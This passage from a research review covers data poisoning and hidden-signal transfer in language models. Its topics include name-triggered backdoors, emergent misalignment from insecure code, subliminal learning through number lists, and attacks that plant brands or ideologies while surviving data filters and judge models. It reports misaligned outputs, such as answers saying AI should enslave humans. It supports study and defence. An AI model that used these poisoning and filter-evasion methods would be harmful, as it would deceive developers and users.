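The formula correctly predicts that the effect rises and then falls as the share of poison increases, but not where it peaks. For a dataset of fixed size, the predicted peak is at a share of √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when q = 1. The clean number prompts differ from the poisoned ones only in the name, so q should be close to 1, but the effect peaked at 30% or 35% poison. For the bird names, it peaked somewhere between 2% and 15%, which would require a q of about 0.03 or less. That seems too low, since the clean and poisoned prompts both ask for a bird's name.

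It also leaves out the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main language-model experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, Gemma never answered Michael in German. On the bird names, Qwen3-8B trained with plain gradient descent showed the persona in 8.8% of its answers to Michael and 10.1% of its other answers, so it picked up some of the behaviour without tying it to the name. Clarke and colleagues caution that these runs may have trained too little.

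The formula also fails to match the results when the share of poison is very small. In the formula, more clean data never lowers L, but with 500 poisoned lists, two runs reached 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, and only 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. Training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, usually 128 in the number experiments, and in the larger dataset only about one batch in four contained a poisoned list. Poison doesn't strictly have to appear in most batches, though, because 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones still produced rates of 42% to 62%, when fewer than half of the batches contained any.

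Poisoned examples can sometimes teach the model the link without any clean data. According to the formula, L without clean data stays near 0.03 however many poisoned examples there are. But Gemma answered Michael in German 54% to 84% of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, and every time after 200,000, while still answering everyone else normally. Qwen3-8B learned the link from 30,000 poisoned lists alone when the researchers added Michael's name only after the model instructed to use German had written the lists. The formula doesn't account for the difference between this procedure and the original one, in which 100,000 lists had almost no effect.

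It also does not cover full-parameter fine-tuning. In all nine such runs, Gemma learned to answer Michael in German, but in six it later stopped completely.

With the number lists, neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset predicts the outcome on its own. The same 5,000 poisoned lists produced anything from 0% to 72.0%, and the same share could work well in a large dataset and fail in a small one. Papers disagree about which matters. The results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggest that the number does, but in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which suggests that the share does.

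### A parallel in animal learning

Animals face the same ambiguity when two cues always appear together. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives an example of what psychologists call overshadowing, in which a squirrel finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and a strong smell. The squirrel learns to follow the smell, which is easier to notice, and fails to recognize the tree by its shape in a season when the tree has no smell.

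The standard account is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which updates the strength of each cue after every trial:

new strength = old strength + α × (reward − predicted reward)

The prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate. Once the smell predicts the fruit, the squirrel has no error left from which to learn about the shape. If the squirrel sometimes finds the smell without fruit, the smell loses strength. The next time both cues appear with fruit, the prediction is too low, so the shape gains strength. Clarke and colleagues point out that their clean examples play the same role as the smell without fruit.

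*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) describes a Bayesian version of the Rescorla–Wagner model that is even closer to the ridge regression. It starts by assuming that associations are probably weak, which works like the penalty on large coefficients. It also explains why presenting the stronger cue without a reward after joint training makes animals respond more to the weaker one. The basic model can't explain this because it never updates an absent cue. It is unclear whether language models behave this way, because Clarke and colleagues mixed their clean and poisoned data instead of training on one after the other.

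The competition account isn't settled for animals either. In *The fate of redundant cues*, Jones and Pearce (2014) trained rats with sounds and images that signalled sugar water. One sound always came before the sugar water, but alongside an image that already predicted it. Another sound came before it only half the time. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts a weaker response to the first sound than to the second, but the rats responded more to the first. The parallel with animals therefore makes homeopathic learning less surprising but doesn't show how it works in a language model.

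### Why checking examples one at a time can miss the backdoor

A reviewer who reads the poisoned number lists will find only numbers, and the old bird names are genuine. Even training a model on the suspicious examples alone, a much more thorough check, would have revealed no German answers and very little misalignment. The examples are dangerous only when combined with others that are harmless on their own, so a filter that scores each example separately cannot detect the problem.

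Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* that language models can identify the training documents responsible for a behaviour when those documents show it openly, but that this is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the whole dataset.

Developers could create the conditions for such a backdoor by accident. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the outputs of several specialized models, one of which has an unwanted trait. That model's subject could then act as the trigger, since the other models' outputs would provide contrasting examples without the trait. The new model might show the trait only on that subject, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

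There is some evidence that commercial models pick up accidental links of this general kind. Murray, Qi and colleagues (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026) examined models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and found behaviours tied to incidental features of the separate datasets used in training. For example, a model might reject a true fact because the question has a particular format. They did not test whether contrasting clean data strengthened these links.

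Auditors would get more reliable results by training a model on the full mixture and then testing it with the names, formats and system prompts that appear in only part of the data. In the reward-hacking experiment, these tests would have included the inoculation prompt and revealed the misaligned answers.

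## How narrow training spreads to unrelated subjects

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of text can change a model's answers on subjects that the text never mentions. Sometimes the change is small, such as a planted word appearing in a related task. But models trained to write insecure code have also produced text praising Nazi ideology, and training on economics answers has shifted the views that models express on criminal justice.

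### Planted words on other tasks

How far planted content spreads beyond its target varies between studies. In PoisonForge, the spillover rate averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6% for any single attack. In *Localize-and-Detect*, 23 of 108 poisoned models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses on some task other than the target.

Much of the gap comes from how the two papers combine results across tasks. PoisonForge averages over 50 tasks, so a task on which 60% of responses mention Guatemala adds only 1.2 percentage points to the result. *Localize-and-Detect* looks for the worst of 140 tasks, with up to 90 responses on each. When Sun and colleagues averaged over those tasks instead, the median model had a rate of 1.0%, below the mean of 1.38% that PoisonForge reports for Llama-3.1-8B, the model used in all 108 attacks.

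Llama-3.1-8B also had the highest average spillover of the 12 models in PoisonForge, where the other 11 averaged 0.39%. The same audit might therefore find less leakage in another model. The choice of tasks probably matters too. *Localize-and-Detect* used only open-ended writing tasks, in which a model can mention an unrelated country or year, while PoisonForge's 50 tasks probably include some with short, fixed answers.

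The effect of the poison budget is less clear. PoisonForge used ten poisoned examples, and two thirds of the models in the later paper had 30 or 50. Sun and colleagues don't break down the 23 leaking models by budget, but they do for another test, in which they removed the target task from the audit and checked three other tasks per model. The audit still found planted content on one of those tasks for 1 of the 36 models with ten poisoned examples, 4 of the 36 with 30 and 3 of the 36 with 50. More poison may increase leakage, but these numbers are too small to say by how much.

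The target task made a larger difference:

| Target task (36 models each) | Median attack success rate | Median rate on other tasks | Models reaching 60% on another task | Models with a higher rate on another task than on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 78.3% | 2.7% | 16 | 3 |
| Dialogue | 65.0% | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Fact-based stories | 16.7% | 1.1% | 6 | 23 |

Most of the attacks that targeted fact-based stories worked better on another task. Two models poisoned to mention a name did so in about 20% of fact-based stories, but in about 80% of responses to a story task from Hippocorpus, the collection behind PoisonForge's event stories. These models had apparently learned to put the name into stories in general, and the list of facts in the target task left little room for it. Another model, poisoned with years planted in poems, wrote a planted year in more than 10% of responses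 on 106 of the 140 other tasks.

The base model produced this content at an average rate of at most 0.24% for a fixed word or sentence and 3.4% for a category, so the poisoning caused the leakage. A tester who checks only the attacker's chosen task would miss the leakage.

### From insecure code to general misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied a change that is harder to define than a planted word, which is easy to count. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of this kind.

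The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended crimes. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

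In control experiments, training on secure code in the same format didn't make the model misaligned, so the cause isn't simply training on code. Training the model to comply with harmful requests, which is what people usually mean by removing a model's safeguards, didn't make it misaligned either. The model trained on insecure code still refused most such requests.

In the most informative control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Training on these examples didn't produce broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the text of its answers, since inserting a flaw without telling the user suggests bad intent in a way that supplying one on request doesn't.

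The training data doesn't have to be code either. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned models on 14,927 of these sequences, with the instruction removed. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so a reader could have noticed something odd. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, most often when the test question copied the format of the training data. Training on numbers that GPT-4o had written without the evil instruction had almost no such effect.

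One popular explanation was that the misalignment depended on safety training, which might teach a model a clear idea of bad behaviour that fine-tuning could bring out. The researchers tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. After training on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web application. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the safety-trained version. The exact rates mean little, because an answer such as a pop-up saying "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned reply. But models trained on secure code rarely gave such answers, so safety training can't be necessary for the misalignment.

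### From economics to criminal justice

Insecure code is harmful in itself, but a model can also shift after training on data that a company might have good reasons to use, such as one-sided business advice. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers in dry academic prose and was told not to use partisan vocabulary or mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation.

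A judge model placed the answers to questions on other subjects on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average score before it:

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
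| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity and inclusion | 50 | +0.152 |

The subjects ranged from criminal justice and the environment to holiday plans. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on balanced economics answers also shifted the model to the right, so the subject of economics may itself account for part of the rightward shift. Comparing the left- and right-trained models with each other avoids this problem, and they differed by 0.354.

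The pattern of scores was nearly the same with judges from three other providers and with multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. The shift was much smaller on OpinionsQA, a set of survey questions by other researchers. The model's partisan score on it started at +0.05 and went to +0.01 after right-leaning training or +0.07 after left-leaning training.

Leading questions drew the most alarming answers. When asked about race and IQ, one right-trained model attributed most of the gap in test scores to genes, which the original model had rejected. A left-trained model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, training on right-leaning economics raised the score from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that probe hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that probe hard-left views. Either the model gave extreme right-wing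 answers to left-wing questions, which would be a purely ideological change, or the training made it less cautious with leading questions of any kind, which would not.

Graham and colleagues also rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. After the model was trained on this text, its answers about health became more credulous, shifting by 0.48 on a similar scale. They also challenged dangerous delusions less. For example, when a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the trained model's reply was sympathetic, whereas the original model's reply had corrected the claim. But scores on the neutral control questions shifted by 0.27, more than half as much as on the health questions, so the judge's scores may partly reflect the magazine's tone rather than belief in pseudoscience.

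### A persona that the model already has

Fine-tuning a model on pricing strategy advice can change its views on prisons. A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. The model then also tends to express that writer's views on unrelated subjects.

Bayes' rule shows how examples that are harmless one at a time could have this effect together:

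new odds of the persona = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the probability that the persona would write that example, divided by the probability that the model's usual assistant would. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and a conservative economist is only 1.1 times as likely as the usual assistant to write each answer. After 100 answers the odds are about 1.4 to 1, and after 200 they are about 19,000 to 1. A moderator who reads one answer at a time would see almost no evidence of a persona. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, and the odds would grow more slowly because 200 answers on one subject aren't independent evidence.

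There is also evidence from inside the models. Betley and colleagues describe several follow-up studies, including *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which looked for features that training on insecure code strengthens. It found a "toxic persona" feature that then became active on prompts unrelated to code. In *Persona vectors* (2025), adding directions corresponding to such features raised the amount of misalignment and subtracting them lowered it, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

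If fine-tuning mainly selects a persona, examples in the prompt should be able to select it too. Berczi and colleagues (2026) found that putting facts about one person in the prompt can make a model take on that person's identity without any change to its weights. When Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the prompt, the examples reproduced most of the shift on economics questions, but little of the right-trained model's shift on other subjects.

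They interpret the difference as something fine-tuning adds. However, the prompted model saw only five examples, while the fine-tuned one saw 200, four times each. By the formula above, five weak examples would hardly change the odds. A prompt with all 200 examples would be a fairer comparison.

Graham and colleagues also tried this method on data from other studies. Prompting with examples from a model trained to claim consciousness produced the related preferences in 27.4% of cases, close to the 31.5% from fine-tuning. Telling the model to adopt the persona produced them in 82.3%, so fine-tuning had not simply installed the persona as a person would describe it. Examples of insecure code in the prompt caused no broad misalignment. The researchers think prompting can't override safety training.

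Another of their results doesn't look like the effect of a persona. They asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose it 54% to 55% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning economics 39% to 42%. Conservative economists aren't known to prefer these directions, so at least some of the spread probably comes from association with the word "right" itself. Preferences between east and west didn't change, which fits this explanation.

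### Why the change doesn't stay narrow

The persona explanation does not fully explain why the behavior spreads, since a model could fit the insecure-code data just as well by writing flawed programs and staying helpful everywhere else. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models tend to learn the general solution because it is more stable and efficient than this narrow one.

A small example shows what efficiency could mean here. Let the model's tendency to do harm be a + s·b on coding prompts and s·b on all others. The weight a affects only code, while b belongs to a general feature, such as a malicious persona. The number s is how strongly the network already represents that feature. Training has to raise the tendency on coding prompts by 1. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

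a = 1/(1 + s²), b = s/(1 + s²)

The tendency on other prompts then rises by s²/(1 + s²). If s = 1, half of the effect spreads to other prompts. If s = 3, 90% spreads, and the squared size of the change is a tenth of that for the narrow solution (a = 1, b = 0). If the general feature is weak, with s = 0.1, only 1% spreads.

Training on ordinary helpful answers about other subjects would penalize the general feature, just as training on clean number lists penalized the task in the experiments with the name Michael.

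Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps and found that the two kinds of harm did not grow together from the start, so the example is too simple in at least one respect. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40, but in their preference for misaligned answers only after about step 40. Coding then kept improving as misalignment rose, so stopping training early would not cleanly separate the two.

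### When spillover is unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general version of this argument. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on prompts outside the fine-tuning set. For gradient descent on a few examples with a squared loss, and weights that stay close to their starting values, they show that

spillover ≥ constant × (γ × r / σ)²

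Here r is the distance between the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples and the new targets, and σ is the greatest sensitivity of those outputs to a change in the weights. The overlap γ is the smallest effect on the other prompts of any weight change of size 1 that the fine-tuning examples can directly produce. If γ is large, training can't fit the examples without changing the model's answers to other prompts.

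In the coding example, r is 1, σ² is 1 + s² and γ² is s⁴/(1 + s²). The part in brackets is therefore s²/(1 + s²), which is exactly the change that spread to other prompts.

The theorem also explains why keeping an update small doesn't guarantee that its effects stay within the trained subject. A penalty on the size of the update would shrink a and b in the same proportion, so the model would become less malicious only to the extent that it also learned less of the insecure coding. This fits with what Kaplan and colleagues found, that keeping a model's weights close to their earlier values protected its old knowledge much less than keeping its output probabilities close.

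Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained each model on two groups of artificial inputs, then fine-tuned it on relabelled examples from one group. The more directions the two groups shared, the more the outputs for the other group changed. Penalizing changes to the weights made those changes smaller, but the outputs for the other group still changed substantially when the groups shared many directions.

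In another test, spillover grew as the researchers moved the second group farther away, which they take as evidence against explanations based on distance between inputs. But they moved the group by making its inputs larger, and larger inputs produce larger changes in output in a linear model, so this test is less convincing than the experiment with shared directions.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. The proof assumes that the number of examples times the number of outputs per example is far smaller than the number of weights. A language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary at every position. Training on 200 answers of 100 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 128,000, involves 2.56 billion outputs, which isn't far below the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The bound also weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the direction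 with the least overlap. Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming the explanation in real language models needs more detailed experiments.

These accounts are largely compatible. A persona that the model represents strongly is a general feature with a large s, and the theorem describes the resulting spillover. Graham and colleagues also mention an explanation that doesn't involve a persona, in which a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so strengthening one feature also strengthens others that share its direction. This could explain odd links like the one between free markets and starboard.

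### Disagreement about how common the effect is

*Weird Generalization is Weirdly Brittle* (April 2026) found such broad changes only for certain models and datasets. "Weird generalization" is when narrow, harmless training changes a model's whole persona, as training on old bird names did. A study from August 2026 found that the effect varies with the evaluation questions used.

Even in the papers that report large effects, the size of the effect varies with the model and the training data. After training on insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model that Betley and colleagues tested, and 20% for GPT-4o, but close to zero for weaker models. The economics training moved Gemma-3 12B by −0.04 and +0.09, about one-fifth and one-half of the corresponding shifts in GPT-4.1. The same economic arguments had a weaker effect in the style of a chat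 assistant than in academic prose, perhaps because the chat style is closer to how the model already writes and suggests no new persona.

The format of a question can affect whether a test detects misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when they asked for replies as Python strings, even from models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* reports that at least 75% of the training examples had to be insecure code before misalignment appeared, but Dubiński and colleagues found it with 20% when a system prompt asked for a Python string. A replication that uses only plain questions could therefore miss the effect.

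It is just as easy to read too much into the 20% rate. Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions because they were useful for revealing misalignment, and questions about ruling the world tend to draw villainous answers. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer asking about rice would get a harmful reply. Graham and colleagues' scores for extreme views have the same limitation, because the questions were written to elicit such views.

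The brittleness results weaken the claim that narrow training generally changes a model's character. They don't show that the original findings were errors, because control models trained in a similar way on secure code or ordinary numbers showed little or no misalignment. It is reasonable to accept that the effect exists in some models but to distrust any single estimate of its size.

Most of the evidence also comes from training data written by another language model. Betley and colleagues cite one experiment that used incorrect answers written by people. Training on these answers also caused broad misalignment, but the misaligned models tended to become incoherent, which was not typical of the experiments with synthetic data. Ordinary human mistakes may therefore damage a model differently from a consistent set of machine-written answers, which gives it a clearer persona to imitate.

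## How an association can travel in data that never names the entity

A model that favours an entity can pass the preference on through text that never mentions the entity. The earlier example, in which a model learned from number lists to answer Michael in German, suggests this. Attackers can use such hidden signals to change a model's attitude to a person or country. Other attacks put the entity's name where a developer is unlikely to look, and they need far fewer examples.

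### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). In their best-known experiment, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model came to prefer owls after training on those lists.

The teacher, a chat model given an instruction such as "You love cats", continues thousands of number sequences. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the instruction. The researchers then ask the student in many different ways for its favourite animal.

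Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student chose cats in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, up from 3.1% before training. A control student, trained on number lists from a teacher without the instruction, chose cats 2.9% of the time, so training on number lists alone didn't create the preference.

The effect was weaker with other kinds of text. The rate was 63.1% when the teacher responded to random gibberish and 34.3% when it answered medical questions. Li and colleagues think that random inputs activate more of the network. But a medical question, unlike a number sequence, has a correct answer, so the teacher's preference may have less room to influence the response.

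It is less clear whether the student learns an attitude or just a link to the animal. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an image generator drew cats more often when a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher processed its text prompts. The paper reports that transfer depends little on whether the teacher loves or hates cats. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. A student that had merely learned to say "cat" more often would sometimes do so.

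### Why copying the teacher moves the student its way

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and Δ is the change that gave the teacher its preference. Let J be the matrix that says how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the loss is half the squared difference, the student's first step is

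step = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step points the teacher's way, we take its dot product with Δ:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. It points at least partly towards the teacher unless Δ has no effect on the outputs for these prompts. The argument holds even if the prompts have nothing to do with cats or owls.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the shared starting point matters. Both weights start at 0. The score for the number 747 is a + b, and the score for "owl" is b. The teacher has a = 0 and b = 1, so both of its scores are 1. A student trained only to match the teacher's score for 747 raises a and b equally, stopping at 0.5 each. Its score for "owl" is now half the teacher's, even though the word never appeared in its training data. But in a student with a different internal structure, the score for 747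 might be a − b. Matching the teacher then gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so the student's score for "owl" falls from 0 to −0.5.

Li and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no task. The teacher learned to read digits. The student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, but it then read 75.2% of real digits correctly. A student whose starting weights differed from the teacher's read 9.5% correctly, about the same as guessing. Transfer also disappeared when the researchers froze the layers that the two kinds of output share.

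The guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that after that, a student can match the teacher's visible outputs while moving in directions unrelated to the hidden trait. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal up to a point, but beyond that it can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers.

The experiments with language models also differ from the theory because the teacher often has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instruction. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of its preference, so the vector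 explains much of the effect but probably not all of it.

This account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Adding the vector directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and student models trained on numbers didn't learn to favour these animals either.

### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Early results suggested that they must, since number lists from GPT-4o had almost no effect on Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small open models whose developers had released several versions, and retrained some versions themselves. They gave the teacher a preference by fine-tuning it, trained students with many different settings, and counted how often a student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The results for Pythia,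 a model with 160 million parameters, were:

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, far more runs beat every control than chance would produce, so shared weights aren't strictly necessary, though they make a very large difference. The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical gain without shared weights was even smaller than 0.8 points. The best run without shared weights gained 61.1 points, but the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

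Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. It can be much stronger in one direction than the other. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop at different points in pretraining, so a model that learns little from numbers it generated itself may still influence another model.

Sharing a base model seems to matter less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In this setting, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the probabilities can reveal the entity even when the text doesn't. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each position, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

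In some models, much of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An inspector with comparable lists from an unbiased teacher might notice the unusual frequencies, but couldn't tell from them which animal was involved.

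### An effect that depends on the training setup

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer rises and then falls as the rank of the LoRA matrices increases, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and that it disappears under full-parameter fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and none with plain gradient descent. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia using full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and a much higher learning rate than usual. The claim in Nief and Fu's title is therefore too strong, although larger chat models may behave differently from Pythia.

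The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". At the best LoRA rank, wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same prompt, and in 12.9% when it used no system prompt. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen", and little remained when they applied them everywhere except that word. The model's own name had become something like a trigger, so a tester who leaves out the usual system prompt could miss the preference.

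### Turning hidden signals into an attack

Number lists would look odd in a dataset for an assistant, and they transfer associations poorly between different models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, avoided both problems by using ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. They told a teacher model to love a target and to answer briefly. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They used about 100 search patterns per target to remove examples that referred to it. They then had GPT-5.1-mini rate each remaining example three times, and discarded it if any rating showed favour towards the target. The remaining data looked like data for teaching a model to be concise. In one example, the user asks what an API is, and the answer is "A software intermediary."

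The researchers then asked the students 50 variants of questions such as "Name your favourite ___". GPT-4.1 trained on data from Gemma-3 named Reagan in 80% of its answers, Catholicism in 64%, the UK in 50% and Stalin in 33%, even after a random tenth of the examples was removed. Models trained on clean data almost never named the targets. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points, but that is small compared with these effects.

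The attack doesn't need a shared base model. Data from Gemma-3 also made Qwen3-14B name Reagan 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74% of the time, although the newer Gemma-4-12B did so only 6% of the time. The order was different for Catholicism (12% for Qwen, 40% for Llama and 38% for Gemma-4), so it is hard to predict which model will pick up which preference.

Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn the same associations between a target and certain wording during pretraining. Some of the pro-UK examples support this. One answer about party preparations lists "bin liners", and a message of sympathy begins "Oh, love, how dreadful." These are British expressions, so at least some of the signal has a meaning people can recognize, unlike the signal in the number lists.

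Steering vectors didn't reproduce the attack. The researchers used a vector from Gemma-3-4B to produce data for Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2. The resulting text contained open praise of the target, yet in most settings the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time. Blank and colleagues' account predicts weak transfer of hidden signals between different models, but it doesn't explain why open praise was less effective than text that had passed the filters.

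### What the data filters missed

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. Two defences looked for unusually frequent words. Two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge, one without telling it about the attack and the other with a full description. Another had the same model rewrite every answer. Four converted the examples to vectors and looked for outliers or suspicious clusters. The last was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets, which no actual defender would have.

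On GPT-4.1 mini, the share of answers that named the target after some of these defences was:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of a tenth (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
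| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The word filters and judges removed less than 6% of the poisoned examples, although both caught every example of an older backdoor attack that used the odd word "BadMagick". The informed judge's result is less surprising because the same model had screened the data for favourable references while the researchers were building it, so a different judge might find more.

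The researchers describe the reductions from rewriting as marginal, but for Reagan the rate fell from 78% to 24%, a large improvement even if it leaves a clear preference. Rewriting did not lower the rate for the UK, where it was higher than in the control.

### A planted brand that grows through distillation

A model can also inherit an association through distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the answers of a larger "teacher" that has been poisoned. Companies often use distillation to train small models. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added 25 poisoned examples to the 10,000 used to fine-tune a teacher, Gemma2-9B. In these examples, summaries of product reviews recommended an invented company called Gibble. They then trained a student, Gemma2-2B, on 5,000 of the teacher's answers,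 including 500 review summaries.

The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of new review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither advertised it on other tasks. The difference is within the variation between the three runs, but the student also had the higher rate in every other pair of models tested. With Gemma as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student, the teacher's rate was 55.6% and the student's was 74.6%.

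The growth was much larger when the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples over several tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher mentioned Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. This is probably because the student trained on far more advertisements. The teacher trained on only 50, but it advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers on the student's ten tasks, so roughly 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training examples contained an advertisement. These were spread across ten tasks, so training probably did little to tie Gibble to any one of them.

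The planted content can be broader than a fixed word. In another test, the attacker wanted children's poems to be set in the United States, whatever their title. The poisoned teacher set 76.0% of its poems there, and the student set 89.0%.

### Chemistry problems that change advice about privacy

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples either hide the entity or show it in an answer. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) instead put the entity in the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. The question and the correct answer stay the same, so a developer who checks only the answers will find nothing wrong.

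The researchers altered 10 of the 1,000 traces in a public dataset, all for organic chemistry problems, so that they mentioned an invented textbook. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the dataset. When users asked for chemistry study materials, the model recommended the book 79.0% of the time. In a second attack, the chemistry traces mentioned NordVPN, and the model recommended it in 69.0% of its answers about online privacy, a subject that none of the training questions covered. The base model recommended neither the textbook nor NordVPN in response to these questions.

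False beliefs were harder to plant. The model repeated a planted chemistry error in 43.0% of its answers and an exaggerated claim about VPN anonymity in 22.0%. An attack on code worked best. With 200 altered traces among 20,000 programming examples, the model imported a planted, unverified library in 98% of its web-scraping programs, even though the poisoned examples came from other programming tasks.

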